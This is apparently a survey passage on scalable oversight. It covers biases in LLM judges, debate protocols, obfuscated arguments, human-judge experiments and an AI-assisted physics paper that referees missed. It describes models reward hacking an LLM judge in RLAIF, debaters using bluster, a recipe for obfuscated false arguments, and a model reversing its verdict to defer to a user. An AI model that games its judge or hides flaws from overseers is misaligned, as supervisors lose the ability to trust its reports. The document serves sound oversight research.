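Other research has found that AI judges prefer text they can predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) first examined the tendency of some models to favour their own answers, using Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had already chosen between two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

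Nobody had told GPT-4 which answers were its own, so Wataoka and colleagues suspected that it was responding to familiarity. They measured this by *perplexity*, which is based on the average surprise per token:

perplexity = e^(surprise ÷ *T*)

Text has low perplexity for a model when the model might easily have written it itself. Five of the first six judges the researchers tested favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of those did so more strongly than people did, as did later Llama models. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest preference for its own work, so they could not test whether perplexity explains that preference.

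Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand. If so, these judges penalise what they don't understand, as human readers do when they find a text hard to process. The languages experiment seems to show the opposite, but it measured something different. Wataoka and colleagues compared two answers to the same question, presumably in the same language, so any bonus for the language would cancel out. They also used surprise per token, which hardly varied between languages. The chat answers fit their finding quite well, since they scored lower when they were more surprising than others in the same language.

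A preference for familiar text could also explain Heilig's results, though less easily, because an image like a pooling eschaton ought to surprise any reader. Perplexity measures how predictable the words are, whether or not they make sense, so a model that has learned to write ornate prose might assign fairly low perplexity to Heilig's nonsense. Someone with access to the models' token probabilities could check this by calculating the perplexity of his sentences.

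### What else the judges reward

AI judges don't all have the same taste. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. Each judge picked the better answer in a pair and separately compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then estimated how much each attribute mattered to each judge, using a model similar to the one that adjusts public rankings for length:

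probability of choosing answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇))

Each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, and each *w* is the weight the judge seems to give that attribute. The term *b* accounts for any general preference the judge has for answer A.

Judges who chose different winners still agreed about the attributes 85.9% of the time. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over which advice on home workouts was better, although they all found the same answer more specific. Judges disagreed partly because they weighted the attributes differently. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B did the same with empathy.

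Agreement was much lower on the attributes that matter most to a supervisor. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed about which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. Some of this disagreement is expected, because judges who disagree about the facts will often choose different winners. But it suggests that the high average agreement is weak evidence that the judges can check an answer, since a judge can see that one proof is more detailed than another without being able to follow either.

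Preferred answers tended to be more verbose in Nectar, a dataset whose labels came from an AI system's preferences, and less verbose in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels came from benchmarks. Two datasets can differ in many ways, but a developer who tuned a judge on Nectar could easily end up with one that favours the wrong answers in PPE Best-of-K.

Cao and colleagues also found a way to change a judge's priorities with fairly little effort. They kept its judgments about the attributes and learned new weights from each dataset's labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. But the method needs reliable labels, which are hardest to get for work that people can't check.

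### When the judge supplies the reward

How a judge's bias affects training depends on whether the model can change whatever earns the higher score. Many training methods generate several answers to the same question and reward the ones that score above their average. If all the answers are in Hindi, each gets the same half-point bonus, which raises the average by the same amount and so has no effect. But if the model can choose its language, the bonus can lift Hindi answers above the average. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to earn more reward just by switching languages.

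Developers can reduce this problem by subtracting a separate correction for each language. In tests, this cut the difference in acceptance rates between languages by 60.9% on average. It didn't remove the whole difference, partly because the size of the bias varied from one answer to another.

A bias toward ornate prose would be harder to remove, because a model can make almost any answer more ornate. If a judge adds two points for pseudo-literary language, and the model writes a clear answer that deserves 7 and an obscure one that deserves 6, the judge gives them 7 and 8. The average is 7.5, so training encourages the worse, obscure answer and discourages the clear one. The judge would favour obscurity as long as it lowered the quality of the answer by less than two points.

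The trained model may later become a judge itself. Wataoka and colleagues warn that a judge that prefers familiar text could reinforce its own style, which would be fairly harmless if that style were plain but could worsen the problem if it were ornate. Heilig believes that a preference for nonsense can pass from one model to the next in this way, and The Star reports that the effect carried over between versions in his tests. That is weak evidence about the cause, since successive GPT models presumably share much of their training data and methods.

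Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several models as judges and giving less weight to a judge's score when the text is very predictable to that judge. A mixed panel should help where the judges' preferences differ, and Cao and colleagues found differences in many of the priorities they measured. It would help less with a bias the judges share. The evaluators in the languages experiment came from several model families but gave the highest scores to largely the same languages.

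## Debates before judges who cannot check every step

In *debate*, a second AI system gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The two systems give their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the opponent can find a mistake, the judge may have to check only that point, whereas prover-verifier games try to make the whole solution easy to check.

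The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every place on Earth.

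Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how this can work. Suppose Alice overstates how many primes there are below a million. She also has to say how many are in the lower and upper halves of the range. Those counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again points to a wrong one. After about twenty rounds they are down to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

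Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes working out perfect play in many board games. Without a debate, the same judge could handle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. They treat this result only as an analogy for human judges. Perfect play in the debate also means that Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie.

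### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on tricky physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics than the debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was false, and therefore that the argument contained an error, but neither could say where it was.

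A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a suitable number X and claims separately that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number.

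Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice, since a judge could learn that searching for factors is much harder than running the test. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

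They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses another claim A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one of them is therefore wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each statement in the same way, using a new uncertain claim. Seven rounds of this produce 128 statements, of which exactly one is false.

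Consider a slightly shorter argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. One step is wrong, nobody knows which, and each challenge lets the judge check a single step. One challenge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, ten have a 10% chance, and a 90% chance takes ninety challenges. Suppose a judge hears 200 arguments like this, half of them sound and half with one flaw, and allows ten challenges to each:

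| Judge's rule | Sound arguments accepted, out of 100 | Flawed arguments accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless a challenge finds a flaw | 100 | 90 |
| Reject unless someone has checked every step | 0 | 0 |

A judge who accepts every argument that nobody can refute accepts 90% of the unsound ones. Rejecting every argument that is too long to check avoids those mistakes but means losing every true conclusion that needs a long argument. Ten checks that find no error barely help the judge choose between these rules, because 100 of the 190 arguments that pass them are sound, which is 53%, up from 50% before any checking.

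The strict judge in this example penalises difficulty, but the trusting judge doesn't give credit for it. If the arguments had only ten steps, ten challenges would expose every flawed one, and the trusting judge would still accept every sound one. The extra length only adds undetected errors.

The honest debater needs to do more than say there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, one side calls the argument reliable, the other calls it suspect, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be correct.

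Checking a few steps works much better when an argument's conclusion can hold despite some mistakes. If at least twenty of the hundred steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, ten random checks of a failed argument would find an error about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough or robust enough for this kind of checking, and they think many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

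Asking the honest side for a shorter argument may not help. Experts often trust an idea because it has worked for them before, and may need many steps to justify it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly notes that the version of a calculation a person could check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own version is short. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had around thirty claims when less than half of the argument had been filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a small claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

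### Betting against the estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid the problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, and she gains more when Bob's error is larger.

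A simplified version of the 100-step argument shows why this helps. Bob knows that one step is false but not which, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. Suppose she picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

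Betting that 99% is too high also gains her nothing on average. Under the older rules, Bob lost when he couldn't find the flaw, but under these rules Alice can't gain by hiding a flaw so well that even she no longer knows where it is.

But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Even if all 100 steps were true, he could give each a 99% chance of being true and insist that the conclusion was probably false. Each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, so Alice would have very little to expose.

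Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small doubts about its parts. They measure this with a number ρ. If the chance that any one of the smaller claims has the wrong answer is at most ε, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is false. The paper's own example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, Bob would have to cast 25% doubt on every favourable study, so ρ is only 4. Alice can expose a 25-point error much more easily than a 1-point error.

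The proof also assumes that Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly and that the person at the end judges the last one correctly. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and in the proof, the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims he assesses at once. Alice would therefore have to divide a long argument into a few parts at a time rather than a hundred.

Bob doesn't need stability to defend himself against a dishonest Alice, because her false claims earn her little on average either way. But an honest Alice also loses if her only argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, as the strict judge does, but fewer, because it still accepts long arguments that are robust. Long mathematical proofs are an obvious example of arguments that can lose this way, since a proof normally fails if any one step fails. The Lean checker can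 check formal proofs without any debate, but no such program exists for an argument about whether a drug is worth taking.

The theory is also still changing, and a version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two AI models to play the game with questions about long passages, and report that this did not produce truthful reasoning. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the training could teach. But their models had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models.

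### Experiments with hidden text

Most experiments on debate have made the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding information from it. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about an image of a handwritten digit and could reveal only a few of its pixels to the judge, an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

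Later researchers hid text instead of pixels. They usually use QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The debaters can read the full passage, and the judge can't. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns and found no significant gain in people's accuracy. Michael and colleagues let the debates run longer in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debaters argued freely and quoted the passage as evidence, and judges could ask them questions. Judges answered more accurately after these debates than after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the right answer half the time.

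Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used AI systems of different strengths as debaters and advisers. Judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive but worse when a lone adviser was stronger, because they agreed with strong advisers more often, including when the advisers were wrong. In a debate, a persuasive debater defending a false answer at least faces an equally persuasive opponent.

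These experiments provide little evidence about arguments that a judge can't follow, because a judge who hasn't read the story can still understand and use sentences quoted from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* leaves open whether obfuscated arguments would become an obstacle on harder questions.

Debate has been less reliable when no information is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges on a wide range of tasks. Debate without hidden information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

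Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on programming, logic and mathematics, where the work can be hard to follow. Debate beat consultancy only when the weaker judge was capable enough. In one successful pair, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, a fairly small gap in ability. If this threshold also applies to people, debate could stop helping human supervisors at about the point where they most need it.

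### Human judges without hidden passages

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Each person judged a claim before and after reading three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments, acting as either two opposing debaters or a single adviser, and had relevant sources to cite in both roles.

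Carro and colleagues tested claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as "mirror life". Each person judged a single claim before and after an exchange, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters or adviser. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start out with a false belief about the general subject. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Experiment | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
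|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate did better both times, though the evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. Their debate group began well below 50%, so judges would have improved by almost nine points just by switching to random guesses. The consultancy group started at about 50% and couldn't have gained this way. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, and with so few, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

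In the larger experiment, final accuracy among people with mainstream views was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also found that people ended up agreeing with a lone adviser in 84% of the sessions where the adviser was right and 63% of those where the adviser was wrong. Some of this agreement may be deference to the only expert in the conversation. A judge can't defer in this way in a debate, because both debaters are the same model and trusting it gives no reason to prefer either side. This may be one of debate's main advantages over consultancy, although neither experiment isolates its effect.

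Debate also made judges' confidence somewhat more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser. Judges in the consultancy condition would have scored better, at 0.25, by always answering 50%.

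Neither experiment hid a passage from the judges or made the arguments hard to follow. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to keep each turn to 100 words to hold people's attention, and an obfuscated argument with 128 steps wouldn't fit in that space.

Carro and colleagues found more mixed results with AI judges. After debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

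### Training with an opponent

All these experiments tested whether a debate helps the judge decide the question being debated, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate.

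Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a later Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the feedback. One model, Alice, wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and an LLM judge decided whether they were right. When the judge's verdict was the only reward, Alice learned to fool the judge, so its scores kept rising even though its real accuracy soon peaked and then fell.

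The researchers then added Bob, a second model rewarded for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. Alice's accuracy rose to a higher level than before and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. For example, if those two methods had reached 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would have reached about 69%.

Bob learned to fool the judge too. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also used bold type and capital letters and announced that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early experiments with no length limit on his visible text, this worked so well that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The instructions in the 2026 paper of the same name limit a debater to 150 words, not counting private reasoning.

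Bob's tactic is closer to the confident tone that swayed crowdworkers than to an obfuscated argument, because a judge could understand every word Bob says. But the word limit also keeps long arguments out of the experiment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may exclude some substantial criticisms along with the bluster. If it does, the judge could miss subtle mistakes in Alice's work.

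### When people know the model is usually right

In most consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time, so trusting the adviser is useless. Real supervisors are more likely to face a system they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) studied that situation in two experiments, with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right 75% of the time.

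The first experiment, which the extended version of the paper (2025) describes in detail, had 192 participants. Each person guessed the answers to four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Before the discussion, half the people also read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate. People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the discussion, they were right 73% of the time if they had read both sides and 69% if they hadn't. That difference was too small to show that reading both sides helped overall, and neither group was more accurate than the model.

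When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not, apparently because they were less ready to follow the model. On average, talking to it multiplied their odds on its answer by about three, compared with five for the other group. The researchers hadn't planned the accuracy comparison, so it needs to be repeated, but Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with weak AI judges.

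In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. In the first wave of participants, those with the lists did slightly worse. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions about wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so the result partly reflects poor advice. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answers were also right 73% of the time, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment.

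More worryingly, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose a careful researcher starts out 75% sure of the model's answer, and research exposes one in five wrong answers but never counts against a right one. When the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

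0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%

So this researcher should become slightly more confident in four out of five wrong answers. But confidence in the fifth should fall to nearly zero, which would lower average confidence in wrong answers from 75% to 63%. In the experiment the average rose, so people seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing. There were only twelve wrong answers, though, and some may have been unusually hard to disprove.

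Participants' comments fit this explanation. One found nothing that disputed the model's answer and concluded that it must be correct, much like the judge who accepts any argument that nobody can refute. Another struggled to understand a legal question and leaned towards the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". This deference resembles the first half of the guru effect, in which people trust a source instead of understanding what it says. But no participant gave the model extra credit for being obscure, and the experiment didn't compare clear answers with confusing ones.

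### The score to beat

If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who agrees with everything it says will also be right 75% of the time, so a supervision method that leaves judges at 73% has added nothing to overall accuracy. In ordinary consultancy, the model is assigned the correct answer only half the time, so the same judge would score 50%. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new methods with *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it actually prefers. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a supervision method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. The debate experiments run by Rahman and by Carro did not make this comparison, because their lone advisers argued for assigned answers.

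Simple deference may also explain some earlier encouraging results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone, and suggested that questioning the model closely had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions. They found that people had taken fewer turns on the questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and had done best when they didn't consult the model at all. People could produce this pattern by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

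That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching a mistake by examining the model's reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows the answers to 30% of some two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question:

| Who answers | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 | 65% |
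| Model alone | 0.75 | 75% |
| Person where they know, model elsewhere | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 | 82.5% |

Now suppose a better model is right 95% of the time and knows everything the person knows. All its mistakes are on questions the person can't answer, so the pair also gets 95% and no longer has an advantage over the model alone.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. Recchia and colleagues also didn't find the pattern in questions about long stories, where few people could have known the answer beforehand.

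However, people who simply defer to the model never catch its mistakes. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, though in 20 of those the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Judging by the overall scores, they also failed to accept about 100 of its 576 right answers. This trade-off would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible in medicine.

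This tradeoff gets worse as models improve. If people kept rejecting right and wrong answers at their previous rates, but the model was right 95% of the time, they would reject about nine right answers for every wrong one they caught.

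## AI-written research before expert readers

The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments had little training in the subjects they judged. Referees for scientific journals are supposed to be experts, although they often judge work that few people fully understand. In 2025 the journal *Physics Letters B* accepted a paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu writes that the journal paper's main idea came from GPT-5, and that he thinks it is the first such paper published in theoretical physics. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, soon argued that the journal paper's central test measured the wrong property.

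### What the paper tested

In quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation describes how the state of a system changes over time. The equation is linear, so adding two solutions gives another solution. In a nonlinear version, the rule for changing the state would depend on the state. Steven Weinberg proposed such versions in the 1980s to test whether quantum mechanics is exactly linear.

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) considers whether nonlinear theories are compatible with relativity. If two events are too far apart for light to travel between them in time, relativity has no fact of the matter about which came first. A physicist can therefore slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and the choice should not affect the predictions.

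Hsu's test takes two such points, *x* and *y*. It moves the state forward slightly at *x* and then at *y*, does the same in the opposite order, and compares the results. Let *H* be the ordinary rule for changing the state, let *N* be the nonlinear addition, and let [*A*, *B*] stand for *AB* − *BA*, which is zero when the order makes no difference. The results match if

[*H*(*x*), *N*(*y*)] + [*N*(*x*), *H*(*y*)] + [*N*(*x*), *N*(*y*)] + *iħ*(δ_y *N*(*x*) − δ_x *N*(*y*)) = 0

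The last term describes how a small step at one point can alter the nonlinear rule at the other. *ħ* is a physical constant and *i* is the square root of −1. GPT-5 suggested this approach while Hsu was checking whether it understood one of his old papers. He accepted its offer to sketch the calculation, and it produced the key equation within seconds.

Hsu applied the test to three nonlinear theories. Weinberg's kind, in which the addition at each point depends only on the state at that point, passed as long as operations at distant points did not interfere with each other. The other two, in which the addition at one point depends on the state at other points, failed. One of these was a recent theory that Kaplan and Rajendran had designed to avoid faster-than-light influences.

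In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Oppenheim compared these results with those for ordinary linear theories:

| Theory | Local (each point's rule depends only on that point) | Nonlocal (it also depends on other points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The result depends entirely on whether the theory is local. Whether it is linear, which was the question, makes no difference.

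This is a serious problem because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown about 35 years earlier that theories like Weinberg's conflict with relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of particles whose spins are always opposite, and Bob's particle follows a nonlinear rule that depends on its average spin. Before anyone measures, the average is zero and the nonlinear term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds that it points up, Bob's must point down, so its average is no longer zero and the nonlinear term switches on at once, however far away Bob is. Hsu's test includes neither linked particles nor measurements, so it can't detect this conflict.

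Hsu argued that Weinberg's theory would eventually fail the test, because operations at distant points would start to interfere as the state evolved. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, found this argument inconclusive and probably wrong. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, gives a proof that the theory continues to pass. Diósi and Oppenheim disagree about whether such a theory is compatible with relativity in other respects, but both reject the main conclusion of Hsu's paper. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) described as rebutted the claim that nonlinear theories typically fail this kind of test.

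### Why reviewers may have missed it

In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim initially dismissed the paper as a very complicated answer to a question that physicists had settled decades ago, but wrote that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. He noticed the deeper problem only on closer inspection, and then updated the post. An expert who thought the complexity was pointless still missed the error at first, which looks much more like failing to spot a mistake than giving the paper credit for being difficult.

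The error was probably easy to miss because the key equation seems to be correct. A referee could check every line of its derivation and find nothing wrong, because the mistake was in what Hsu concluded from it. Hsu says the referee asked him to try the test on Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, which suggests that the referee engaged with the details and had accepted the test itself.

Hsu's method of checking had the same weakness. He had one AI model produce a result and others look for mistakes, using GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max. In his example of a checking prompt, he asks the model to "review each equation and each reasoning step". A model could do this perfectly without checking whether the equations answered the original question. Hsu treats agreement between models as a fairly good sign that a result is right, but several models can agree because they all checked the same thing.

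The method did help Hsu elsewhere. One model suggested using ideas from axiomatic quantum field theory, which he didn't know well, and the other models disagreed about whether this made sense. He studied the subject and concluded that the suggestion was wrong. He says that an expert in one field can find a proposed link to another "extremely exciting" without being able to judge it. This is close to credit for difficulty, and it can affect an expert as easily as a layperson because the expert is a layperson in the second field. Hsu writes in *How useful is AI for research?* (2026) that a persuasively written but mistaken conceptual leap is more dangerous than a calculation error.

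The referee probably did not defer to GPT-5. The paper's acknowledgements say Hsu used AI primarily to check results, format the text and explore related work, so a referee who relied on them would not have known where the main idea came from. The referee may have deferred to Hsu, who has published in physics for decades, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none found the error without a strong hint. In an earlier attempt, Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its verdict when he mentioned the previous work. GPT-5.1 did better and reported that the paper contributed nothing new. The test was informal, and newer models have replaced all three. But a model that reverses its verdict as soon as the user objects may be deferring to the user rather than assessing the objection.

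Hsu replied in a comment on Oppenheim's post that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the test even though they believe it avoids the old problems, and suggested that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He also called the condition "necessary but not sufficient". If so, a bad theory can pass without discrediting the test. Kajuri partly agrees, and thinks the test could help rule out theories whose nonlocality is hard to see.

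This is a better defense of the equation than of the paper. Hsu writes in the abstract that nonlinear modifications lead to violations of the condition, but nonlocal linear theories violate it too, so a violation does not show that nonlinearity caused it.

### Complex writing as a failing cue

One paper shows that an error like this can get past a referee, but not how often it happens. Kusumegi and colleagues have much more data, but on a different question. They found that the usual link between complex writing and publication reversed in AI-assisted papers.

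The researchers analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To compare complexity and publication, they used more than 260,000 manuscripts from 2023 onwards. To identify AI assistance, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looked for its typical word choices in later abstracts. This method probably misses authors who heavily edited the AI's text.

Their complexity measure reverses the sign of a standard readability formula, the Flesch Reading Ease score:

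complexity = −(206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word)

A paper with an average of 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores −42.7. Raising these averages to 25 words and 1.9 syllables raises the score to −20.7, which counts as more complex. Most of the increase comes from the slightly longer words. A language model can make these edits to any paper in seconds, whatever the quality of the research.

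AI-assisted manuscripts scored higher for complexity in all three repositories. The link with publication also reversed for promotional language and for a grammatical measure of complexity, so the reversal does not depend on one formula.

An editor who cannot tell which papers had AI help has to judge complex papers as one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of plainly written papers deserve publication, with or without AI help. Among complex papers, 50% of those written without AI deserve it, but only 30% of those written with AI. If half of the complex papers are AI-assisted, 40% of all complex papers deserve publication, the same as for plain ones, so complexity doesn't help the editor choose. If the AI-assisted share rises above half, complexity becomes a reason for doubt. The editor's old rule of favoring complex papers would fail even though complex writing still went with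 better work among authors who wrote without AI.

Reviewers may also have less time to check the research behind the writing. After authors started using language models, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, compared with similar authors who had not. If every author's output rose that much and total reviewing time stayed the same, each paper would get 27% to 37% less time. Reviewers would then probably miss more errors, even if difficult prose did not impress them.

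The increase was larger for some groups of authors who were less likely to be native English speakers, reaching 89% in one repository. Some of the complex prose may therefore come from good researchers who previously struggled to write in English. An editor who rejected papers for being polished would penalise them unfairly. The data also end before more advanced reasoning models arrived, which may have changed the relationship again.

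None of this shows how many wrong papers reviewers accepted. Hsu's paper, for example, would count as a success because a journal published it. Measuring false positives requires work that someone can judge independently.

### Research problems with known solutions

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a project run by mathematicians, comes closer to this. The mathematicians published ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, but kept the answers encrypted so that no AI system could find them online. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the mathematicians released their solutions on 13 February.

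A problem that someone has already solved is a better test of expert judgment than an open problem. A grader who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to the part of an AI proof that should deal with it. With an open problem, even a specialist may not know which step to suspect most.

However, a known solution helps less here than it did with the school problems in Kirchner and colleagues' study. If the correct answer to a problem about a father's age is 45, any solution that ends with 75 is wrong. But when the task is to prove a given statement, every attempt ends with that statement, whether or not the argument works. An AI proof may also differ from the known one, and then the grader has to check unfamiliar steps.

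*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers of the first batch set no rules for taking part and did not grade the attempts, treating the exercise as preparation for a formal benchmark. They created, tested and graded that benchmark between March and June 2026. According to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), it had ten new questions and four entrants: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built around AI models.

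First Proof is meant to show how good the systems are, and a count of correct proofs would do that. To find out whether difficult proofs mislead experts, graders would also have to record one verdict after a first reading and another after a full check. Comparing the two verdicts, separately for correct and wrong proofs, would help to distinguish errors the graders missed from credit they gave because a proof was difficult.

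### What a computer can check

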